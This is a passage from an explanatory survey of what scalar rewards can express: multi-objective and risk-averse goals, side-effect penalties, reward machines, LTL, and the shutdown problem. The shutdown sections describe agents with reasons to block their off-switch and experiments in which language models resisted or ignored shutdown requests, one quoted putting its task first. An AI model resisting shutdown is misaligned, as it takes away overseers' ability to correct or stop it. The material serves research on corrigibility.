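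Suppose a robot has enough battery for four hours of work a day and serves two clients, Ann and Ben. It can spend all four hours on Ann, all four on Ben, or two on each. If an hour for Ann has weight a and an hour for Ben has weight b, the three policies are worth 4a, 4b and 2a + 2b. The last is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy strictly best. It ties for best only when a = b, and then all three policies tie.

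If the robot loses time travelling between clients, the balanced policy may provide only 1.8 hours each. With any positive weights, it then scores lower than at least one of the other policies. The robot could instead toss a coin every morning and spend the whole day with one client. That would give each client more time on average, 2 hours a day, but on any particular day one client would get nothing.

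Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, distinguish two ways of applying a rule that isn't a weighted sum. The designer can average each objective over many runs and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each run and then average the results. For a designer who judges a policy by the client who gets less time, the two methods disagree:

| Policy | Average hours for Ann and Ben | Lower of the two averages | Average of each day's lower figure |
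|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ann | 4 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss every morning | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both clients every day | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Skalse and Abate's theorem is about rules applied to the averages. Here the coin toss ranks above both policies it mixes. Under any reward, a mixture's value lies between the values of the policies it mixes, so no reward can express this ranking, even with unlimited memory.

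The day-by-day version gives each day a utility, so it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A reward can express it if the state includes the hours each client has received so far and the robot gets its reward at the end of the day. Vamplew and colleagues describe the same construction for thresholds, and warn that learning from a single reward at the end of each run is slow.

Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules of this kind. A single reward can express them only in special cases:

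| Rule for ranking policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Strict priority: use a lower objective only to break ties on the higher ones | The lower objectives rank policies exactly as the top one does, or in exactly the opposite order, or not at all |
| Worst case: compare policies by their lowest expected return | The same objective is lowest for every policy |
| Threshold count: compare how many objectives reach their pass marks | On each objective, either all policies pass or all fail |
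| Constraint: bring one objective up to its pass mark, then maximise another | Both objectives rank policies identically, or no policy gets above the mark, or none falls below it |

The threshold count is the clearest example of why these rules fail. With two objectives, a policy can meet the thresholds for none, one or both, so the rule has only three ranks. If a reward gives two policies different values, mixtures of those policies take every value in between. A reward therefore produces either one rank or infinitely many, and cannot reproduce the rule's three.

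Rules with a constraint are common in safety work, and they also violate independence. Suppose a company wants its robot to make as many deliveries as possible, with at most a 5% chance of a collision per day. The fast route makes 10 deliveries with a 10% chance of a collision, and the slow route makes 6 with no risk, so the company must choose the slow one. Now suppose the robot has a 50% chance of spending the day in the garage. The fast route then averages 5 deliveries with a 5% chance of a collision, which is within the limit, and the slow route averages 3, so the company's preference reverses, as the variance-averse designer's did. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

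### Risk and running totals

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a policy that reliably earns 5 and one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the sure 5. Expected utility theory can represent this preference. If utility is the square root of the total, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of 3.32, or 1.66. Any concave utility function, meaning one that rises more slowly as the total grows, produces some aversion to risk, and all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still hold.

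A Markov reward has difficulty expressing a utility equal to the square root of the total points an agent earns. The first point adds 1 to that utility and the fifth adds only 0.24, so the reward for the same action in the same state would have to shrink as the agent earned more. But a Markov reward can't depend on what the agent has already earned.

Skalse and Abate consider two Markov rewards whose returns rank every pair of trajectories the same way. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is always a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The two rewards therefore also rank all gambles the same way. A designer can't make the agent more cautious about gambles by changing the reward's numbers while keeping its ranking of trajectories. This rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the logarithm and the quadratic.

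The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the discount factor is at least 0.5. Skalse and Abate don't know whether this is necessary, but their proof depends on it, and practitioners nearly always use a higher value. The second, more important condition is that the two rewards agree about every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't happen in the environment.

There are exceptions if we consider only the histories that are possible in a given environment. A tree-shaped environment has only one path to each state, so the whole history can be read from the state, and a designer can write a reward that expresses any attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate give this little weight, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward wouldn't produce the same behaviour in another one. Adding a running total of reward to the state is a more practical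 way to get the same effect.

A fixed discount factor also limits which goals a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues let the factor vary from step to step, which allows a reward to express one kind of risk aversion without any memory. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per delivery, and each delivery multiplies all later rewards by 0.9, with no discounting for the passage of time. Five deliveries are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.10. Eleven are worth about 6.86, so an even chance of eleven or none is worth 3.43, and the robot prefers the sure five. This works for exponential utility, where each delivery shrinks the value of further deliveries by the same proportion, but not for square-root utility, where the proportion changes with the total.

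Penalties for variance are harder to handle. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding to the state. A reward that depends on the first payment can make this policy optimal, but that expresses the goal only in the weak sense. The variance-averse designer's ranking of delivery plans violates independence, so no amount of memory will let a reward reproduce it.

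### The argument over "reward is enough"

These results bear on a dispute over how much intelligence an artificial agent can gain by maximising a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover them, and enough social intelligence to mislead rivals about where the nuts are. Similarly, an agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might, in a rich enough world, learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

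Silver and colleagues' main claim is about which abilities arise from pursuing a reward. They explicitly separate it from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals, and they suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. The impossibility theorems therefore don't refute the main claim, but they are relevant to a supporting remark that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities".

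In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted combinations are not sufficient. Some good compromises, such as the robot giving each client 1.8 hours, are not optimal under any set of weights, and no single number can represent a lexicographic order. Silver and colleagues had argued that maximising one cumulative reward is the general problem, and that a method for solving it would also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that having one reward is the special case, since a method for any number of rewards also works for one.

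Vamplew and colleagues are right about strict priorities and about compromises that must hold in every run. Their point about weights is weaker if only averages matter, because once randomised policies are allowed, a compromise is optimal under some set of weights whenever no other policy does better on every objective at once. It may still tie with policies the designer doesn't want.

The two sides can both be right about risk because they define reward differently. Silver and colleagues treat reward as a signal from the environment that can depend on the agent's whole history. Such a signal can reward the agent for increases in any utility function, so it can represent ordinary risk aversion. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

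Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, and the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and hunger can be part of the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which criticizes the reward hypothesis, concedes that having many drives doesn't defeat it.

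Its own objection is that drives often work as minimum requirements, which break independence. For example, an animal with plenty of water still needs food. But whether such a requirement breaks independence depends on whether it applies to an average over runs or to single runs. A limit on the probability of starving breaks independence, as the limit on collisions did, but assigning a very low utility to any life in which the animal starves does not.

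Vamplew and colleagues' remaining arguments are practical. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can learn policies for many different trade-offs, so it can adapt quickly if people's priorities change. It can explain, for example, that it took a slightly slower route to halve the risk of a collision. It can also detect when people's preferred trade-off is unclear, and stop or ask. Their example is a factory system that recognises a loose parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They acknowledge, however, that multi-objective methods generally need more computation and are less developed than standard ones.

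Vamplew and colleagues worry most about the pebble collector, which resembles the thought experiment of an AI that converts all available resources into paperclips. Separate objectives would only partly help. The pebble reward is dangerous because it leaves out nearly everything people care about, and a safety objective covers only the harms the designer thought to include. The agent also still has to choose one action. Vamplew and colleagues say that their preferred method also combines the objectives into a single number, but the agent does this internally, with a utility function that people can inspect and change.

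### Are these goals incoherent?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal which breaks the axioms makes no sense, so it doesn't matter that a reward can't express it. This is convincing for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best choice among the three, and will keep paying a little money to swap each option for the one they prefer, without end.

Goals that break independence also face a serious objection. Bowling and colleagues argue for a principle they call sequential consistency, under which what an agent should do after some event must not depend on what would have happened otherwise. The company with the 5% limit on collisions violates this principle. Before anyone knows whether the robot will stay in the garage, the best plan is to take the fast route if it goes out. Once the company learns that the robot will go out, the fast route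 carries a 10% risk, so the company has to switch to the slow one, even though its plan already covered this case.

The company could reply that its limit applies to the risk assessed in advance, and that it will stick to the plan. This is a reasonable way to manage a fleet, where the law or an insurer may set a limit on total accidents. But the company then has to send a robot on a route it would reject if it considered that trip alone. It also has to specify when it assesses the risk, because a daily limit and a yearly limit can require different routes on the same morning.

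Researchers also disagree about which kinds of randomness the independence axiom should cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Many training methods give an agent a bonus for varying its actions. This bonus violates independence if the axiom covers the agent's own choices, because the axiom then implies that choosing randomly between two equally good actions is no better than taking either one. Under the narrower axiom, the bonus is consistent with rational preferences.

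The charge of incoherence is much weaker against the other goals. A judge who can't rank speed against safety hasn't contradicted themselves, and Drago and colleagues treat the refusal as information about where two objectives conflict. Strict priorities may be impractical, but Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite problem with strict (lexicographic) priorities always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as a problem with an ordinary reward does. A constrained problem may have no such policy, and its best policy may have to randomise. They attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which strict priorities satisfy and constraints violate.

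Preferences can break the fifth axiom and still be coherent. An owner might want an extra delivery more on a bad day than on a good one, and someone else might take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0. Both can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. Their preferences fit a utility function over whole histories, and a reward can often express them once the state includes a running total.

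## Can a reward ask for something to stay possible?

A running total records what an agent has already done, but some instructions are about what the agent could still do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can follow this instruction without ever going back, but it breaks the instruction as soon as it enters a place it can't leave, even if it would have stayed there anyway.

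Philosophers call facts about what is possible "modal", so Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. They suggest that these tasks may produce more robust behaviour. For example, if engineers train a robot in a simulator that understates some danger, it is safer to tell the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly get into trouble than to tell it only to avoid trouble.

### One building or every building

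A modal reward function takes the same inputs as an ordinary one, plus the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, an agent might earn 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 1 point whenever it enters a state from which it can't get back to the start. Applying the second rule requires the transition function, because it determines which states the agent can get back from.

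Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking.

The first part holds because a fixed environment has a fixed list of states with no way back, so the designer can attach the penalty to those states directly. The second part follows almost immediately from the definition of "vacuous", but an example shows why it matters.

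Suppose a robot starts in a hall between a cellar and an attic. In one building the cellar door locks behind it, and in another the attic door does. One policy is to go to the cellar and stay there, and another is to go to the attic and stay there. Each policy produces the same rooms and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives it the same value in both. But a designer who wants the robot to be able to return to the hall prefers the attic in the first building and the cellar in the second. Basing the reward on the robot's whole history doesn't help, because each policy's history is also the same in both buildings.

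As with attitudes to risk, Skalse and Abate give little weight to a reward that matches the goal in only one known environment, because writing it would require the designer to list every state that has a way back. One could reply that a computer can work out the list from a model of the environment or from experience. The best-known methods for limiting side effects work roughly this way.

### Side effects

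If a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase is in the way, the robot earns more by breaking the vase if going through it saves a step. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a house contains many other things the robot could break.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for reducing what is possible:

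total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because it still lets a robot cook break the eggs it needs for an omelette, as long as the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

Their measure d, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all the states in the environment:

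d(s; s′) = (1/number of states) × sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching x under the best policy for getting there. In another version, R is also lower when x takes longer to reach. The "max" means that only losses in R count.

For example, suppose a room has three rows and four columns. A box stands in the second cell of the middle row, on top of the robot's charging point, and the robot stands directly above it. The robot can push the box but can't pull it. If the robot steps straight down, it reaches the charging point in one move and pushes the box against the bottom wall. If it walks round to the left of the box first, it needs three moves, but it pushes the box to the right, where the box is still clear of the walls.

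The box can be in any of 12 cells and the robot in any of the other 11, which makes 132 states. While the box is clear of the walls, the robot can reach every state. Once the box is against the bottom wall, the robot can't get below it to push it back up, so the box can only slide along the bottom row.

| Where the box is | Cells it can still reach | States the robot can still reach | Penalty compared with the start |
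|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the walls | 12 | 132 | 0 |
| Against the bottom wall | 4 | 44 | 2/3 |
| In a corner | 1 | 11 | 11/12 |

If each move deducts 0.1 points and the run ends at the charging point, the direct route avoids 0.2 points of deductions but incurs a penalty of β × 2/3. The detour is therefore better for any β above 0.3, although the designer never mentioned boxes or walls.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that its penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In their box grid, a robot that pushed the box sideways and then back ended up on the wrong side of it and couldn't restore the exact starting position, so the measure gave this harmless push the same maximum penalty as the harmful one.

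Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Their method is called attainable utility preservation:

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing for a step. In the box room, pushing the box against the bottom wall would reduce the highest return the agent could get on "have the box in the top row" to zero.

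The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated reward functions by default, and found that five were enough. They say this works because the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer forgot to state.

### Where the penalties go wrong

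Krakovna and colleagues built small grids in which plausible choices of baseline reward strange behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

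Turner and colleagues' baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes both incentives but misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after a robot puts it on the belt. Simulating what would happen next if the agent did nothing more corrects this. With the correction, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviours in Krakovna and colleagues' grids. The simpler reachability measure still failed to distinguish small damage from large, whichever baseline they used.

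The weight of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' grids, side effects reappeared when λ was too small, and the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced the attainable return on every auxiliary goal to zero. Finishing therefore brought a penalty of λ and a reward of only 1.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting λ while the system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the attainable returns with arbitrary scoring functions, so it no longer needs exact values for every auxiliary goal. But a guarantee about a rate is less useful when a single mistake would be a disaster than when people can tolerate occasional mistakes.

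Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, partly because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it hides. Hiding leaves it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than being switched off would.

Even so, the version of their method that learns without a model of the environment failed this test. In their grid, the agent could disable its off-switch at either of the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once makes a return of 250 attainable. Waiting one step still leaves time to disable it, so the attainable return is then 249. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would make it 250. Simulating several steps of inaction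 again gives a much larger penalty.

### A reason to avoid the off-switch, and a reason to press it

The requirement that people can still switch an agent off is also modal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and is on course to make six more today when someone reaches for its switch. It will earn 6 more points if it blocks them and none if it lets them press the switch. Maximising reward therefore favours blocking, even though the reward function doesn't mention the switch.

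In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that this problem is common. They consider an agent that has learned to maximise a reward function that fits its training and now faces a new choice between shutting down and continuing. If such a function favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for an unfamiliar state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. The new function favours continuing if the discount factor is close enough to 1. If there are many such states, most of the functions that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

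"Most" matters only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that assuming this ignores how systems generalise. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even though training never covered that case. Experience with shutdown requests may likewise carry over to new ones.

Experiments on language models give both sides some support. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when told not to. Thorstad replies that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance, and that in a Google DeepMind follow-up, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

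Those were mostly models from 2025. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and gave seven newer models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Failures were much more common without the check. On the same set, Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23%.

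On that set, the models most often gave the request looking suspicious as their reason (39% of failures), and in another 22% they put the task first. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the delivery robot's motive, but Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason may not be the real one, and they didn't test whether reward training caused the behavior.

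A designer could try to fix this by giving the robot a bonus for being switched off. With a bonus of 5 points, the robot still does better by blocking the switch and making its six deliveries, but with a bonus of 7, it does better by getting someone to press the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent's reward is negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where it is zero, so the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, warn that an agent that prefers shutdown might misbehave on purpose to make people shut it down.

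Only a bonus of exactly 6 removes both motives, and the right figure changes with every delivery and every new order. The bonus must therefore always equal what the robot could expect to earn if it stayed on. This approach, called utility indifference, makes the reward depend on what the robot could have done, so the reward is again modal.

Someone also has to compute that figure correctly. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that an agent with a correcting term of this kind accepts human correction in a broad range of simulated worlds. But the proof assumes that the world satisfies a condition about preserving the agent's reward function, and that the agent breaks ties in favour of actions that leave that function unchanged.

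Thornley and colleagues point out that even with a perfect balance, the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off-switch working.

### Training an agent to have no preference

Thornley and colleagues propose giving up the completeness axiom, which says that an agent can rank any two options. Earlier theorems showed that agents satisfying completeness and some other innocuous-looking conditions will often have a reason to cause or prevent shutdown. Thornley and colleagues would instead train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The robot should prefer a short day with five deliveries to one with four, and a long day with ten to one with nine, but have no preference between any short day and any long one.

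Having no preference differs from indifference here, as it did with the taxi rides. A robot indifferent between a short day with four deliveries and a long day with ten would prefer a short day with five to that same long day, so it would have a reason to bring the short day about. Under Thornley and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

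The training has to make the agent choose randomly between lengths and well within each length. The agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the run. For each coin, it earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. The first factor depends on earlier runs. N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each repetition of a length makes it less rewarding.

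Suppose there are two runs and two possible lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects every coin it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.949 if it has the same length as the first, and 1.054 if it doesn't. An agent that always chooses the same length earns a total of 1.949. One that chooses between the lengths with equal probability on each run earns 2.001 on average. Alternating would earn 2.054, but the agent can't do this because the runs look identical to it and it has no record of earlier ones.

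Unlike a Markov reward, this reward can make a randomised policy strictly better than every deterministic one, because it depends on something the agent can't observe. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under it chooses between lengths with equal probability and does as well as possible within each.

Entropy measured how randomly agents chose between two lengths in a simple grid. It is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an even split. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.995, and ordinary agents scored 0.199. The new agents collected 90% of the coins available for their chosen lengths, compared with 94% for the ordinary ones.

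In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks and tested them on grids that weren't used in training. With one standard algorithm, PPO, the new agents scored 0.75 for randomness and collected 74% of the available coins. Ordinary agents scored 0 and collected 67%. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the new agents to collect more, and suggest that randomness prevented overfitting.

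A more important test is whether the agents will give up deliveries to affect when they are shut down. Suppose the robot has an even chance of a short day with four deliveries or a long day with ten, for an average of seven. Spending time blocking the switch raises the chance of a long day to 90%, but reduces the deliveries to three on a short day and nine on a long one. The average rises to 8.4, so an ordinary agent blocks the switch. An agent that takes the length of the day as given leaves the switch alone, because blocking it loses one delivery either way.

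In *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the same project, the researchers gave two language models choices like this after training them only on choices without chance:

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness between lengths (maximum 1) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
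| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The last row looks much better than the one above it, but a model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would still give something up to influence its shutdown between a fifth and a third of the time. The trained Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which the training was not meant to teach.

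### Objections to the proposal

Thornley and colleagues argue that training an agent to choose randomly between long and short runs would not make it choose randomly between accepting and resisting shutdown. In the real world, they say, resisting only changes the odds of each length, and usually takes effort or resources. An agent that resisted anyway would be like someone who decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that, given some other conditions, an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Whether advanced agents will meet those conditions is uncertain, and Thornley and colleagues call their argument that they will somewhat speculative.

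The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the robot with fewer deliveries for a day of any given length. If blocking the switch also made the robot faster, it would make more deliveries on both short and long days, so having no preference about length wouldn't stop it from blocking the switch. The same is true of creating other agents. One of the researchers concedes that the proposal gives no guarantee against this, but expects exact copies to share the original's lack of preference, and says the agent would not sacrifice performance to hide what it was doing.

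Another difficulty is that the reward rule divides by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of a given length, which nobody will know for a complicated job. But a rough estimate seems to be enough. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division and made one length up to ten times as rewarding as the other, the agents still chose the less likely length at least about 11% of the time.

Thorstad's main objection is that this training lowers performance. If an agent can press a button to get more time and collect far more coins, it should usually press it, but an agent trained this way presses it only half the time, however many coins it gives up. The scores for coins collected don't reflect this loss, because they compare the agent only with the best it could do in the episode length it chose.

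Thornley and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They expect the loss to be smaller in practice, where an agent that ignores its chances of being shut down would work much like one that is certain it can't change them. They have not yet tested this.

Thorstad also doubts that the cost is necessary. The agent in Thornley's 2024 theorem cares only about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, not about whether it tampered with the button. But an agent with any concern for people's wishes could treat a shutdown request as a reason to stop, much as a dog may drop something it wants to eat when told to. The agent could also treat the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

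Thornley and colleagues intend their method for when training has failed to produce that concern. They argue that a lack of preference about the length of a run is easier to train than good values, because the condition is simple and anyone can measure the length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well this lack of preference and good values carry over to unfamiliar situations.

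## Do richer ways of stating a goal remove the limits?

When the right action depends on something the robot did earlier, the simplest remedy is to add memory to the state.

### Adding memory

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives designers a standard way to do this. In the paper's example, a robot in a building drawn as a grid has to fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on any decorations. Reaching the office should earn a point only if the robot has the coffee, and the robot's position doesn't show whether it does.

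A reward machine handles this with a short list of stages. The events in the building determine the next stage and the reward:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End of run | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot reaches the office | End of run | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End of run | 0 |

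Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. The reward depends on the robot's history, but only through the stage. If we define the state as the robot's position together with the stage, the reward is an ordinary Markov reward, and standard learning algorithms work. The robot must also observe the stage, because from the same spot in the corridor it should head for the coffee in one stage and for the office in the other.

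A reward machine can also express the task of using each action in exactly one of two states, which no Markov reward can. Subramani and colleagues build one that records the last action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next action is different. For the robot that alternates between day and night shifts, with a discount factor of 0.5, cleaning in one shift and charging in the other has a discounted return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, whichever shift it cleans in. Doing the same thing in both shifts has a return of 0.

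Memory makes the learning problem larger. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the coffee task with 12 × 9 = 108 grid positions, so two stages make 216 combinations, a manageable number. But a robot that must collect ten items in any order needs a stage for every set of items it might already have, or 1,024 stages. On the same grid, that makes more than 110,000 combinations. Some goals need more stages than any finite machine has. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has reached a state. It can only count up to a fixed limit, with one stage per number.

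The designer also has to know enough to break the task into stages and supply a detector for each event, which researchers call a labelling function. Real detectors make mistakes. Parac and colleagues note that when an algorithm learns a reward machine from experience, these mistakes lead it to learn the wrong machine. Their method treats each detection as uncertain and keeps a probability for each stage. It did about as well as methods with handwritten machines, and better than a recurrent neural network that had to learn what to remember. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case where the labelling function is also unknown.

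Even if the agent learns the machine, the designer still has to define success. In Parac and colleagues' set-up, the agent finds out at every step whether the run has ended and whether it has achieved the goal, so somebody must already be able to recognise a completed task. A designer who can write the machine down still has a reason to do so, since *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports that algorithms learned faster on office grids like this one when they received the machine's structure in advance.

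### Rules for a whole run

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about how a run unfolds. Computer scientists first used it to verify that systems behave as intended. Two formulas describe the coffee task:

F (coffee ∧ F office)

G ¬decoration

F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first formula is true of a run if the robot reaches the coffee at some point and the office afterwards. The second is true if the robot never steps on a decoration. The designer can join the two with ∧, and the agent's objective is then to maximise the probability that the combined formula is true.

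An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so LTL is poor at expressing degrees. Subramani and colleagues show that in an environment with no randomness, a formula can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, because each policy either satisfies it or doesn't. A reward can rank four deliveries above three and three above two.

LTL can also express rankings that rewards can't, because a formula can cover an endless future. Suppose a robot works on a landing at the top of a staircase and can't climb back up if it falls. At each step it falls with probability α, which depends on its policy. The designer's formula "G landing" means that the robot always stays on the landing. If α is zero, the formula is certainly true. If α is at all above zero, the chance that the robot is still there after t steps is (1 − α)^t, which shrinks towards zero, so the robot is certain to fall eventually.

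| Chance of falling at each step | Probability that "G landing" is true | Value if each step begun on the landing earns 1 (discount factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula's score drops from 1 to 0 as soon as α rises above zero, while the reward's value changes smoothly. Subramani and colleagues prove that no Markov reward, and no reward machine with discounting, can reproduce the drop. Discounting makes the return depend almost entirely on a limited number of early steps. A robot with a small enough α will almost certainly complete those steps without falling, so its value must be close to that of a robot that never falls. If all the policies that risk a fall had the same value, as the formula requires, the policy that never falls would have that value too, and the reward could not rank it higher.

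The reward in the table still expresses the task in the weak sense, since never falling is the best policy under that reward. Many designers would prefer the reward's ranking, because a robot that lasts a thousand steps on average before falling is more useful than one that falls immediately.

Discounting does more damage when the goal is simply to arrive. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that has a 90% chance of reaching the office in one step and otherwise traps it permanently, or a safe route that takes three steps. If arriving earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the safe route 0.9³ = 0.729, so discounting favors the riskier route. A discount factor closer to 1 corrects this case, but for any fixed factor, a safe route can be long enough that the shortcut still scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram,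 Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation of such goals into discounted rewards preserves even nearly optimal policies.

Another option is to average rewards over the long run instead of discounting them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a plain average reward still can't preserve the optimal policies for every LTL goal, but that an average reward produced by a reward machine can.

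### Which of these goals can an agent learn?

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy after limited experience. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy must score within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

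They prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the office within 100 steps" qualifies. "F office" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later, and neither does "G ¬decoration", because a robot that hasn't broken anything yet may still do so.

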